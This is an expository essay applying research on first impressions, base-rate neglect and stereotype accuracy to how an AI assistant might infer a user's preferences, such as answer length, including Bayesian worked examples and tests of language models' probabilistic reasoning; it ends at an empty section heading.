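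The judges' agreement with each other barely changed, from .24 to .26. Funder's explanation is that first impressions rest on widely shared stereotypes, so judges can agree and all be wrong. Later they drop some of the stereotypes and agree on something more accurate. For the same reason, if several language models make the same guess about a user, that is only weak evidence that the guess is right.

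Much longer acquaintance makes a clearer difference. Funder also reports that people who had known someone for at least a year agreed much more closely with that person's self-description than did strangers who had watched about five minutes of video. But the acquaintances had seen the person in many situations and may have heard the person's own account, so we cannot attribute this gain to hours of contact alone.

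Letzring, Wells and Funder (2006) had strangers meet under different conditions to study the effects of the amount and quality of information. People who interacted for 50 minutes judged each other more accurately than people who had not interacted, but three hours gave no further improvement. People who could talk about whatever they liked were also more accurate than people whose meeting left less room for casual conversation.

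Funder's chapter gives other examples of the value of good information. In a 1984 study by Andersen, listeners formed more accurate impressions from interviews about people's thoughts and feelings than from interviews about their daily activities. In another experiment, judges assessed neuroticism more accurately after watching people give a short speech on camera than after watching them in a relaxed situation. The speech put people under stress, which is when a tendency to worry is most likely to show.

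### Four steps from behaviour to judgment

Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model explains why the quality of information matters so much. It sets out four steps that must all succeed before one person can judge another accurately, which the W. W. Norton chapter illustrates with courage. First, the person must do something relevant to courage, such as running into a burning building and rescuing a family. Second, the behaviour must be available to the judge, who has to be near enough to see it. Third, the judge must detect it, which could fail if the judge is distracted or has broken their glasses. Fourth, the judge must utilize it correctly by concluding that the rescuer is brave.

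The same steps apply to an assistant trying to work out whether a user wants short answers:

| Step | What must happen | How it can fail in a text conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The user does something that depends on the preference | The user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, which almost anyone would do in a few words |
| Availability | The behaviour reaches the assistant | The user reads two lines of a long answer and closes the window, and the software does not record this |
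| Detection | The assistant picks up the behaviour | The user complained about length last month, but the saved summary omits the complaint |
| Utilization | The assistant interprets the behaviour correctly | The user types briefly on a phone, and the assistant concludes that they want brief answers |

If each of the four steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. The 70% is invented, but it shows how a process can usually fail even when no step is especially weak.

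Funder observes that most attempts to improve accuracy have tried to make judges reason better, which helps only with utilization, the interpretation of cues they have already detected. Similarly, a more capable language model may interpret a short message more sensibly, but it can't use behaviour it never observed. This is a particular problem in text, where the assistant doesn't see a user frown, skim or lose interest.

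Funder suggests that judges can also create better evidence by asking questions or steering the conversation so that people reveal what the judges want to know. He also distinguishes strong situations, in which social rules make everyone act alike, from weak ones, in which people act differently. A party reveals more about sociability than a bus ride, because almost everybody on a bus sits there. A request to translate one sentence is like the bus ride, since users who love detail and users who hate it will send much the same message. An assistant would learn more by giving a short answer with an offer to expand, because the user's response then depends on how much detail they want.

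### Knowing people in general and knowing this person

A judge who knows only what people are generally like can still describe a stranger fairly accurately. For example, most people are reasonably honest and kind, so a judge who assumes that a stranger is too will usually be right. Psychologists call this normative accuracy. Distinctive accuracy means being right about how someone differs from the average person.

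Suppose users rate how much they want four things from an assistant, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings below are invented. The first guess repeats the average user's ratings, and the other two each change the rating for short answers by one point.

| | Average user | This user | Guess 1: the average | Guess 2: wants shorter answers | Guess 3: wants longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
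| Clear structure | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Short answers | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Emoji | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Correlation with this user** | | | **.88** | **.96** | **.78** |

The first guess reaches a correlation of .88 with no knowledge of this user. The third guess reaches .78 even though it reverses the user's main difference from other people. An assistant acting on the third guess would give longer answers to someone who wants shorter answers than most people do.

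To separate the two kinds of accuracy, we subtract the average user's ratings from both the guess and the user's own ratings, then compare the differences. The first guess's differences are all zero, so it has no distinctive accuracy. The second guess's differences have a correlation of .93 with the user's, and the third's have a correlation of −.93.

High early accuracy can therefore come mostly from knowledge about people in general. This is a concern when judges describe one person on many traits and researchers compare the whole description with the truth, as Blackman and Funder did. The W. W. Norton chapter mentions a study in which women judged people they had met more accurately overall than men did, but only because the women had a better idea of the average person.

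This concern does not apply to the correlations in Ambady and Rosenthal and in Carney and colleagues, which measure how well judges told people apart on the same quality. A judge who rated everyone as average would have shown no accuracy on this measure. The judges did detect real differences between strangers, though often only weakly.

The experiment with 431 judges measured both kinds of accuracy. For all traits combined, both were above chance from 30 seconds onwards, but results differed by trait. Judges could tell which strangers were more extraverted or agreeable than others. For conscientiousness and neuroticism, their ratings matched the average person, which requires only general knowledge, but did not reliably distinguish one stranger from another. For openness, their ratings did neither overall.

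Longer acquaintance seems to improve distinctive accuracy. Biesanz, West and Millevoi (2007) studied people who had known each other for months or years. The longer they had known each other, the better they knew what set the other person apart, while normative accuracy stayed level or fell.

An assistant's default response should reflect normative accuracy, which is accuracy about the average user. If most users want correct facts and clear structure, a developer can provide both to everyone without inferring anything about individuals. Personalization improves on that default only through distinctive accuracy, which is accuracy about how a user differs from the average. If a developer tests an assistant by comparing its full description of a user with the truth, the assistant could score well without having learned anything about individual users. A fair test measures how much more accurate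 its description is than a description of the average user.

### What carries over to an assistant

The loss of face and voice may matter less than one would expect. In the 1992 meta-analysis, the six results from judges who had only written transcripts averaged .29, compared with .54 for judges who saw the face and body without sound and .28 for those who had face, body and speech. None of these differences was statistically significant, and they again compare different studies. But the transcript results show that words alone can carry some information about a person. Faces may also add less than people believe. EJP Blog's *How accurate are your first impressions*, a summary by researchers of their own experiments, describes people's intuitions about personality from faces as misleading.

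Murphy and Hall knew of only one study that varied how much text judges read. In that study, by Hall and colleagues (2021), readers judged the personality of college students from two-page personal narratives, which the researchers had divided into fifths. Reading more made judgments of extraversion, agreeableness and openness more accurate. For neuroticism, readers did worse with the whole narrative than with any shorter portion from the beginning, because the last fifth contained no useful evidence of it. Extra text can therefore dilute useful evidence. A personal narrative contains more information about its writer than a request to fix a spreadsheet does, so an assistant can probably learn less from the same number of words.

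Some behaviours are also more consistent than others. In *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* (2019), Murphy, Hall and colleagues measured six kinds of behaviour in five-minute recordings. For five of the six, the first two minutes predicted other facts about people nearly as well as the whole recording did. But earlier work they review found that how long someone spoke in one part of a conversation did not reliably predict how long they spoke in another. Speaking time depends partly on the other person, as message length depends partly on the task. If message length is similarly inconsistent, three short messages in one afternoon reveal little even about how the user will write next week.

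The opening of a conversation may be a particularly poor sample of a user's preferences. Carney and colleagues found that judgments based on the first minute were less accurate for most of the qualities they measured. Someone trying out a new assistant may likewise start with test questions that differ from their later requests. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to give little weight to the first few messages.

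Even impressions as accurate as those in these experiments would seldom justify acting on a minority preference. Suppose again that 20% of users want short answers, and that an assistant picks out the 20% who seem most likely to want them. If its impressions correlate at .39 with users' actual preferences, and both follow a bell curve, about 38% of the users it picks will want short answers. At .55, the correlation for extraversion after five minutes of video, about 47% will, so the assistant will still be wrong about most of the users it picks.

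The experiments also measured personality and performance, while an assistant needs to know what someone wants from a particular answer. Inferring a preference from a trait weakens the evidence further. Suppose an assistant judged extraversion as well as people did after five minutes of video, and extraversion had a correlation of .30 (an invented figure) with wanting short answers. If the trait were the only link between what the assistant observed and the preference, the assistant's judgment would correlate with the preference at about .17, the product of the two correlations. Of the 20% of users judged most extraverted, 27% would want short answers, compared with 20% of all users. A single brief message gave the same increase in the earlier example.

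An assistant can avoid this loss by looking for behaviour that bears directly on the preference instead of estimating personality. Unlike judges watching a recording, it can also ask questions and see how the user responds. For example, it can offer a choice between a summary and a full explanation, then check whether the user makes the same choice for a different kind of task.

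## Experiments on base rates: how one detail outweighs what is typical

A fairly accurate first impression can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the person forming it ignores how common the trait is. Psychologists have studied this mistake, known as base-rate neglect, since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, people read a short description of someone, learn how common each group the person might belong to is, and estimate a probability that should reflect both.

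### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 participants that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a description of each. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated each person's probability of being an engineer or a lawyer. Participants expected a bonus if their estimates were close to those of experts. One description was of Jack, a 45-year-old father of four who has no interest in politics and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

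The researchers could work out the correct effect of the base rate without knowing how strongly each description pointed to an engineer. By Bayes' rule, both groups should multiply their prior odds by the same likelihood ratio. The second group's prior odds (70/30) were 5.44 times the first group's (30/70), so its final odds should also be 5.44 times as high for every description. If the first group puts someone's chance of being an engineer at 50%, the second should put it at 84%. The average estimates were 50% and 55%. The five-point difference was statistically significant, so the base rate had some effect, but far less than Bayes' rule requires.

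The participants did understand the base rate. When the researchers asked about a man chosen at random, with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. They also read about Dick, a married 30-year-old with no children, who was able, motivated and well liked. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to reveal nothing about his profession, so the correct answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median estimate in both groups was 50%.

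Users' requests will often be as uninformative as Dick's description. For example, a request to translate one sentence is no evidence of how long the user likes answers to be, so the probability that the user wants short answers should stay at the base rate of 20%. An assistant that treated the request as the participants treated Dick's description would raise that probability to 50%.

### Judging by resemblance

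Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge by representativeness. They treat how closely someone resembles a typical engineer as the probability that the person is one. Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the example of Steve, whose description resembles the stereotype of a librarian. Farmers far outnumber librarians, but this doesn't make Steve resemble a farmer any more closely, so people who judge by resemblance will ignore it.

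The 1973 paper tested this with a sketch of Tom W., an intelligent, orderly student with little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to their typical graduate student. A second group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the same fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings correlated at .97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students.

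The psychology students knew that the sketch came from projective tests, in which psychologists interpret a person's responses to ambiguous material. They estimated that predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time. With evidence this weak, their rankings should have stayed close to the base rates.

In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions from such sketches were right about 55% of the time, and another group that they were right about 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices (56% compared with 70%), but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. An assistant could make the same mistake by labelling a guess "low confidence" and acting on it anyway.

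In the short-answers example, a judge who sees six more brief messages than long ones and ignores the 20% base rate will be 92% confident that the user prefers short answers, when the correct figure is 74%. Among 100 users with this record, the judge expects to make 8 errors but will make 26. If only 9% of users held the preference, the correct figure would be 53%, but this judge would still be 92% confident.

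### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

People also take too little account of how much evidence they have. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much there is or how credible it is). In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the credibility of the writer is weight. They proposed that people focus on strength and make too little allowance for weight.

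In the running example, strength is the share of messages that are brief, and weight is the number of messages:

| Messages | Share that are brief | Lead of brief over long | Probability that the user wants short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 brief, 0 long | 100% | 6 | 74% |
| 18 brief, 12 long | 60% | 6 | 74% |

If the messages are independent, these two records are equally good evidence, because each long message cancels a brief one. But the unbroken run of six looks more convincing. Tversky's project report *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) describes experiments in which people were overconfident when a small sample was lopsided and underconfident when a large sample leaned only moderately one way.

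This helped reconcile two earlier sets of findings. In experiments by Ward Edwards in the 1960s, people changed their beliefs too little, while Tversky and Kahneman had found researchers too confident that their results would replicate. Edwards had shown his participants large samples of moderate strength, whereas the researchers were judging fairly strong effects in small samples.

We often have strong but scanty evidence about a person we have just met. Tversky describes a study in which participants predicted whether they and someone they had met briefly would cooperate or compete in a series of games. They were significantly overconfident in their predictions about the other person and slightly underconfident in those about themselves.

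An assistant with this bias would personalize too early for a new user who happened to send six brief messages in a row, and would keep the default too long for a long-standing user with a slight but steady preference.

### When irrelevant details weaken a good cue

Irrelevant information can also make people less sure of something they have good reason to believe. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981. They found that people made less extreme predictions about someone when they were given irrelevant facts along with a relevant one.

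Suppose a user has complained that an answer was far too long, and the assistant's memory also records that they live in Leeds, have two cats and play badminton. If these facts are equally common among users who like long answers and users who like short ones, each has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the probability that this user prefers short answers. Someone judging by overall impression might still become less sure, because the user now seems less like a typical person in a hurry.

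Peters and Rothbart support this explanation in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue that irrelevant details weaken a prediction when they make the person seem less typical of the category. Details that seem typical can remove this effect or even strengthen the prediction. The dilution effect and the response to Dick can therefore both come from people judging how well the whole description fits the category.

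The kind of detail matters too. In *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, Fein and Hilton (1992) studied how well people's attitudes to a political party predicted whether they would vote for one of its candidates. Irrelevant details about the candidate weakened this link more when they were of a kind that is usually informative. For an assistant, a user's occupation could be such a detail. Because it is useful for many decisions, it may also influence decisions to which it is irrelevant.

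Researchers disagree about how far dilution is a failure of reasoning. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to conversational norms, since people usually assume that what they are told is relevant. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants judged likelihood ratios for simple visual evidence, and the paper traced the effect to people overrating the useful cue when they saw it alone. If that is right, the more cautious judgment people make after reading irrelevant details may sometimes be more accurate.

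All these experiments tested people. A developer who wants to guard against a similar effect in an assistant can give it only the stored facts relevant to the current decision.

### When people do use base rates

In his 1996 review of this research, *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that the degree depends on the task. He rejected the common view that people routinely ignore them. The 1973 results are compatible with his conclusion, since the average estimate moved by five points. Koehler also objected that experimenters give participants one clear and reliable base rate, whereas those in ordinary life are often ambiguous, unreliable or changing. Someone who gives little weight to a doubtful base rate may be reasoning well.

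Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues showed that participants in a version of the engineers-and-lawyers experiment made more use of the base rate when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves, and so could see that the selection was random. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) also found that people solved about one in six such problems correctly when the information was given as percentages, and nearly half when it was given as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases.

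The running example is easier to follow as counts. Out of 1,000 users, 200 want short answers, and 120 of those begin with a brief message. Of the other 800, 320 also begin with one. So 440 users begin with a brief message, and 120 of them, or 27%, want short answers.

Using the count of 440 also avoids a second kind of neglect. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes neglecting how common the outcome is from neglecting how common the cue is. A judge who neglected both would report 60%, the share of users wanting short answers who send a brief message. That figure excludes the 320 users who send a brief message but don't want short answers.

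Given these criticisms, a developer may do better to present base rates clearly and in a suitable form than to give a general warning about bias. People, and perhaps models, can use base rates presented this way, but someone still has to decide which base rate is right.

### Which users to count

The participants in 1973 knew exactly which 100 people to consider. An assistant's user belongs to many groups at once, and the preference may be more common in some than in others. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. The choice can decide whether the assistant acts, as these invented base rates show:

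| Reference class | Share who want short answers | Probability when brief messages lead by six |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 20% | 74% |
| Users of the essay-feedback feature | 10% | 56% |
| Users asking for a single fact | 50% | 92% |

With a threshold of 90%, the assistant would act only if it used the last class. Choosing the narrowest class that fits the user creates several difficulties.

A narrow class contains fewer people, so its rate is harder to estimate. If the developer knows the preferences of only 12 users who asked a particular question, and six of them wanted short answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Shrinkage helps here too. If the developer gives the overall rate of 20% as much weight as 20 more users, the estimate becomes (6 + 4)/(12 + 20), or 31%.

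The strength of a cue can also differ between classes. Nearly everyone asking for a single fact writes briefly, so brevity is weak evidence of what any of them wants. The table uses a likelihood ratio of 1.5 throughout, so the 92% is probably too high. A developer who changes the base rate for a class should also measure the likelihood ratio in that class.

An assistant can also easily count a cue twice. If the class is "users who write briefly", its base rate already reflects the brevity of their messages, so multiplying by the likelihood ratio for a brief message would count that brevity again.

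Finally, different classes may be relevant to different decisions. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol probably wants a short answer to that question, whatever they prefer elsewhere. The base rate among people who ask it is a good guide to the length of this response, but a poor reason to save "prefers short answers" for later conversations, where the relevant class is users across all the situations in which the note will apply. Often, the assistant can write a short answer because of the question and infer nothing about the user.

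### How language models handle these problems

Language models can often use base rates when a question states them or clearly calls for them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated experiments that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji published in 2019, this time testing an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Both models are far behind the best models of late 2026.

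In one scenario, a man and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Two models each estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then estimated it again after learning that one of the pair had spoken to air traffic control. Each model also estimated how many pilots and how many flight attendants speak to air traffic control. The researchers compared each model's second estimate with the result of applying Bayes' rule to its own figures. Across 840 runs per model, both came close to that result, as people had in the original study.

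But this was an easy test of base rates. In 99% of GPT-4o's runs and 96% of Claude's, the model's own estimates made the cue conclusive, for example because it assumed that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control. If so, anyone who does must be the pilot, whatever the base rate. Human participants gave more graded estimates in a similar hospital scenario. Cues about a user's preferences are rarely conclusive, so the result is weak evidence of how these models would weigh a 20% base rate against a few brief messages.

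The models' stated confidence also depended on the order of the questions. In the hospital scenario, Claude had to judge which of two people was the doctor after learning that one had performed surgery. When it first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, its confidence was 100% in all 210 runs. When it made those estimates last, its median confidence was 95%. An assistant with a confidence threshold between those figures might act or wait depending on how a developer arranged the prompt.

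Vitali and Banaji then had the models rate someone who said that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, compared with 3 to 4 for people. The researchers call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used similar base rates themselves. However, in the hospital scenario the models nearly always assumed that nurses never perform surgery. If so, both people must be doctors and the statement is wrong. The low accuracy ratings are therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear. The results still give developers reason not to rely on how a model rates an inference to tell whether it makes such inferences itself.

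Broader tests give mixed results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, collecting 100 answers per question from each model. One question used the original description of Jack with both base rates. The researchers classed all of the answers to this question from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as rational, and none of those from Claude 3 Opus.

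Three other questions tested whether the models took sample size into account. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all three correctly every time. GPT-4 was right every time on two but always wrong on the third, a similar problem that asked whether 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads or 15 draws from an urn of 100 would better indicate the majority colour. Each bead is replaced after it is drawn, so the size of the urn is irrelevant and the 15 draws are better.

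*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. Details designed to trigger a bias shifted the models' judgments by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. These averages combine base-rate problems with others, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, so they do not measure base-rate neglect alone. Prompts intended to reduce bias lowered accuracy on the judgment questions by 4.4 points, but similar prompts made the models much less likely to choose whichever option came first. In Bini and colleagues' tests, telling a model to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers on questions about beliefs by only about three points.

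### From textbook problems to real users

A model may do well on a famous problem because it has seen the problem before. Bini and colleagues used the description of Jack word for word, and it has been in print since 1973, along with many explanations of the correct answer. When an assistant reads a user's messages, nobody tells it that it is facing a probability problem, what the base rate is or which details are irrelevant.

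Tests on unfamiliar material are therefore more informative. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models search for the best candidates in biochemical datasets as results came in. The researchers estimated each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and its choices. Every model gave too much weight to new results on every dataset and with every type of prompt. Prior knowledge improved performance on average but not reliably.

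This task resembles learning about a user because evidence arrives gradually and the model has to weigh it against what it already knows. But the task involves biochemical results rather than preferences, and models don't always overreact to new information. In the tests by Li and colleagues, models slightly favoured a user's outdated preference when a life event only implied that it had changed. Models may give new evidence too much weight when it is explicit and too little when they have to infer what it means.

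A developer can adapt the 1973 design to test an assistant. They give the model real or realistic conversations and ask for the probability that each user wants short answers, stating a base rate of 30% in one version and 70% in the other. The odds for each conversation should be 5.44 times as high in the second version if the cue is equally strong in both populations. If the estimates barely move, the model is neglecting the base rate. The test doesn't require knowing what any user really wanted.

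Similar comparisons can test for the other errors. Adding a user's city or pets should not change the estimate. If the prompt tells the model to treat messages as independent, 6 brief messages out of 6 should be as strong evidence as 18 out of 30. A model could pass all these tests and still misjudge how much a brief message reveals.

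## Stereotype accuracy: what group membership says about one person

An assistant could take its base rate from a demographic group. If it believes a user is a teenager, it could start from what teenagers usually want and adjust from there. How much this helps depends on whether the assistant is right about what teenagers usually want and on how much teenagers differ from one another. Psychologists have mostly studied the first question, which they call stereotype accuracy.

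### Checking a belief about a group

In this research, a stereotype is any belief about a group, true or false. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, 2015) describes the standard method. Researchers ask people to estimate a figure, such as the share of Asian Americans who complete college, and compare their estimates with the actual figure, for example from census data.

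One measure is the discrepancy, the distance between the estimate and the actual figure. Another is the correlation, which shows whether people's estimates rise and fall with the actual figures across several groups or traits. The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share who want short answers | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Someone's estimate | 40% | 50% | 60% |

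The correlation is 1, but every estimate is 25 to 35 points too high. This person knows which group likes brevity most but would be a poor source of base rates. An assistant that started from 50% for Group B would be as overconfident as one that ignored the 20% base rate. The discrepancy therefore matters more than the correlation when setting a prior, although the best-known claims about stereotype accuracy are about correlations.

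Researchers also distinguish personal accuracy, the accuracy of one person's estimates, from consensual accuracy, the accuracy of many people's average estimate. Consensual accuracy is usually higher, for the same reason that panels of judges did better than single judges in the teacher experiments.

### How accurate the beliefs are

Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein count a correlation of at least .40 as accurate. They note that only 5% of all effects in social psychology exceed .50, and report how often stereotypes do so in a literature of more than 50 studies:

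| Kind of stereotype | Consensual correlations above .50 | Personal correlations above .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| National character | 43% | no data |
| Other, such as occupations and college majors | 96% | 63% |

These figures come from studies with good data on the group. Fewer correlations exceeded .50 when researchers compared beliefs with a convenient but unrepresentative sample. For beliefs about national character, 4% of correlations exceeded .50.

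*Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) reports average correlations of .70 or higher for consensual accuracy and above .40 for personal accuracy in beliefs about race and sex in the United States and Canada. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) summarizes a later review by Eagly and Hall of nearly 50 years of research on gender stereotypes. In 673 comparisons, people correctly picked the higher-scoring sex 85% of the time. The average correlation was .77 for consensual accuracy and .54 for personal accuracy.

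People judged the size of the differences less accurately. They underestimated how far men and women differ in occupation and cognitive abilities, and overestimated how far they differ in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. What someone wants from an assistant is probably closer to an attitude than to an occupation, so a prior taken from common belief may well exaggerate the difference between the sexes. Political stereotypes exaggerate differences even more. Americans usually know which party leans which way on an issue, but often overestimate the gap by half a standard deviation or more.

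### The critics' case and Jussim's replies

A correlation depends on which groups and traits the researchers include. Someone who knows that most nurses are women and most mechanics are men will score well on a list of occupations, even if they know nothing about subtler differences. Short lists also make one person's score unreliable. If a student guesses the graduation rates of five groups at random, the correlation will exceed .50 about one time in five. Chance can't explain the consensual figures above 90%, but it makes the personal figures harder to interpret.

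Researchers can also test only beliefs they have data on. Census tables cover education and income, but nobody has a good measure of which group is more trustworthy. Jussim and colleagues agree that no one can judge a belief's accuracy without a criterion to compare it with. The high averages therefore describe only the beliefs researchers could check, mostly in North America.

Many of the criteria are self-reports, and the choice of criterion can change the result. Researchers find almost no accuracy in beliefs about national character when they compare them with personality questionnaires that people in each country filled in about themselves, but have found high accuracy when they use measures of behaviour. Jussim and his co-authors list national character as an exception and call the conflict unresolved. One proposed explanation is that people rate themselves against their neighbours,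 so a punctual person in a punctual country reports being average. Self-reports could also make a wrong belief look accurate, for instance when people describe themselves as their group is supposed to be.

A more basic objection is that these studies measure the wrong kind of belief. *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, an essay by Bian and Cimpian for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, distinguishes statistical beliefs ("fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus") from generic ones ("mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus"). People accept the generic statement although it is true of very few mosquitoes, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. When people hear an unfamiliar generic statement, most assume it applies to over 90% of the category. The essay also cites an experiment in which people's generic beliefs predicted their expectations about an individual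 better than their statistical estimates did, with an effect 53% larger.

Jussim replied in SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* that Bian and Cimpian had no data on how many stereotypes are generic, and that someone who agrees that "Alaska is cold" needn't think every day there is freezing. He accused them of describing a process that might cause errors and treating it as proof of errors. He argued that if people knew only generic statements, their estimates would be almost unrelated to the actual figures, but the studies show that the two are related.

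That rebuts the claim that people know nothing about the statistics, but not the finding about individuals, which is the one that matters for an assistant. Language models may be more prone to this problem than people, because they learn from text, and people write "teenagers love slang" far more often than they write what percentage do. Either way, a developer would have to measure how accurate a model's beliefs about groups are, rather than assume they match the accuracy of the people in these studies.

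A stereotype that is accurate in one country may be inaccurate in another. According to Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026), the belief that women are the more caring sex is stronger in countries where women are more concentrated in jobs such as teaching. If stereotypes follow the roles people see around them, an assistant with users in many countries can't apply one country's stereotypes to all its users.

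### From a group to one of its members

A stereotype can be accurate about a group without fitting every member. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein make this point against critics, who often call stereotypes inaccurate because of the exceptions. They note that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts whatever the temperature in Juneau and Boston on one January day. But an assistant that personalizes has to predict one user's preferences, which is like forecasting the temperature in Juneau on that day, and an accurate belief about the group can still give the wrong prediction.

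Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second want answers in bullet points. An assistant that knows these figures exactly has a perfectly accurate belief about the groups by either measure. If it guesses that everyone in the first group wants bullet points and nobody in the second does, it will be wrong about 40% of the users in each group. Without knowing the groups, it would be wrong half the time. The correlation between belonging to the first group and wanting bullet points is only .20.

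Membership of the first group has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, the same as one brief message in the running example. The evidence is weaker if the assistant also has to infer the group. If there is a 70% chance that the user belongs to the first group, the probability that they want bullet points is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%.

For a minority preference, knowing a person's group may not change the best guess about them. Suppose 25% of one group and 15% of another group of the same size want short answers. The best guess about any member of either group is that they don't. An assistant that guesses this about everyone will be wrong 20% of the time, and knowing each person's group would not lower that rate.

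Knowing someone's group helps more when people chose their groups according to the tastes being predicted. *Stereotypes and Person Perception*, a chapter of a 2012 book by Jussim, describes an experiment by Brodt and Ross (1998) on two college dormitories, one with a "preppie" reputation and one with a "hippie" one. Other students saw a photograph of a resident, learned which dormitory the person lived in and predicted preferences, such as whether the person would rather eat at a vegetarian restaurant or a hamburger joint. Predictions that matched the dormitory's reputation were right 66% of the time, compared with 43% for predictions that went against it. If every question had two possible answers, students who went against the reputation would have been right 57% of the time had they followed it instead.

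The students themselves decided when to depart from the stereotype, based on little more than a photograph. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate stereotype can be more accurate than a hunch. Jussim and his co-authors consider the handful of studies on this too few for a general conclusion.

### How people weigh the group against the individual

Psychologists call evidence about a particular person individuating information. Locksley and colleagues (1980) tested how much of it people need before they stop relying on a stereotype. Participants who knew only a person's sex, or that plus irrelevant information, rated men as more assertive than women. When participants read about a single relevant act, such as interrupting a student who was dominating a class discussion, the person's sex did not affect their ratings.

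One act seems like very little evidence to outweigh everything someone believes about men and women. Locksley and two colleagues argued in a later paper that letting it do so was an instance of base-rate neglect. If sex does predict assertiveness, and one interruption leaves room for doubt about how assertive a person is, an ideal judge would still give sex some weight.

Krueger and Rothbart (1988) varied how informative the evidence was when people judged someone's personality. People relied less on the category when the information about the individual was more informative. They seem to respond to the relative strength of the two kinds of evidence, though not necessarily in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires.

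Kunda and Thagard (1996) reviewed the research and found the same pattern on a larger scale. Individuating information had an average effect on judgments of about .70, expressed as a correlation. Stereotypes had an effect of about .25 when people had no other information. Jussim estimates that the average biasing effect of stereotypes across studies is at most .10. Kunda and Thagard also proposed that people process both kinds of information at once, so that each can alter the meaning of the other. For example, someone may interpret an ambiguous shove as playful or violent depending on who did the shoving, so a stereotype can influence a judgment that appears to rest entirely on behaviour.

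The same could happen with a user's messages. An assistant that assumes a user is elderly might interpret "can you explain that again?" as a request for simpler language, then record it as evidence of that individual's preference. This evidence would seem to confirm the assumption about age, even though it depends on that assumption.

### When a group prior should fade

According to Jussim's chapter, an accurate stereotype gives the best available prediction when a judge has no information about the individual. When the judge has ambiguous information, they should combine it with the stereotype. When the information is clear and relevant, they should usually ignore the stereotype. Jussim and colleagues illustrate the last case with height. Someone who believes that men average six feet should still judge a particular man to be 5 feet 5 inches tall after learning that he is.

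Bayes' rule makes the transition gradual. The table continues the bullet-point example, with cues that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5:

| Cues in favour of the preference | User from the 60% group | User from the 40% group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 84% | 69% |
| 6 | 94% | 88% |
| 9 | 98% | 96% |

The user from the 40% group is always exactly two cues behind, which makes a large difference at the start but a negligible one after nine cues. A single statement such as "always use bullet points, please" would immediately make the group irrelevant.

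For preferences that come in degrees, shrinkage has the same effect if the assistant uses the group's average instead of the whole population's. Suppose two groups have average ideal lengths of 320 and 280 words, and k is 4. If two users, one from each group, behave identically, their estimates start 40 words apart. The difference falls to 20 words after four observations and to 8 after sixteen.

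This assumes that the group figures are right and that the cues are independent. If the figures come from another country or from common belief, the assistant should give them less weight from the start. If it guessed the group from the user's messages, it should be ready to abandon the guess when the user contradicts it.

### Language models that guess who the user is

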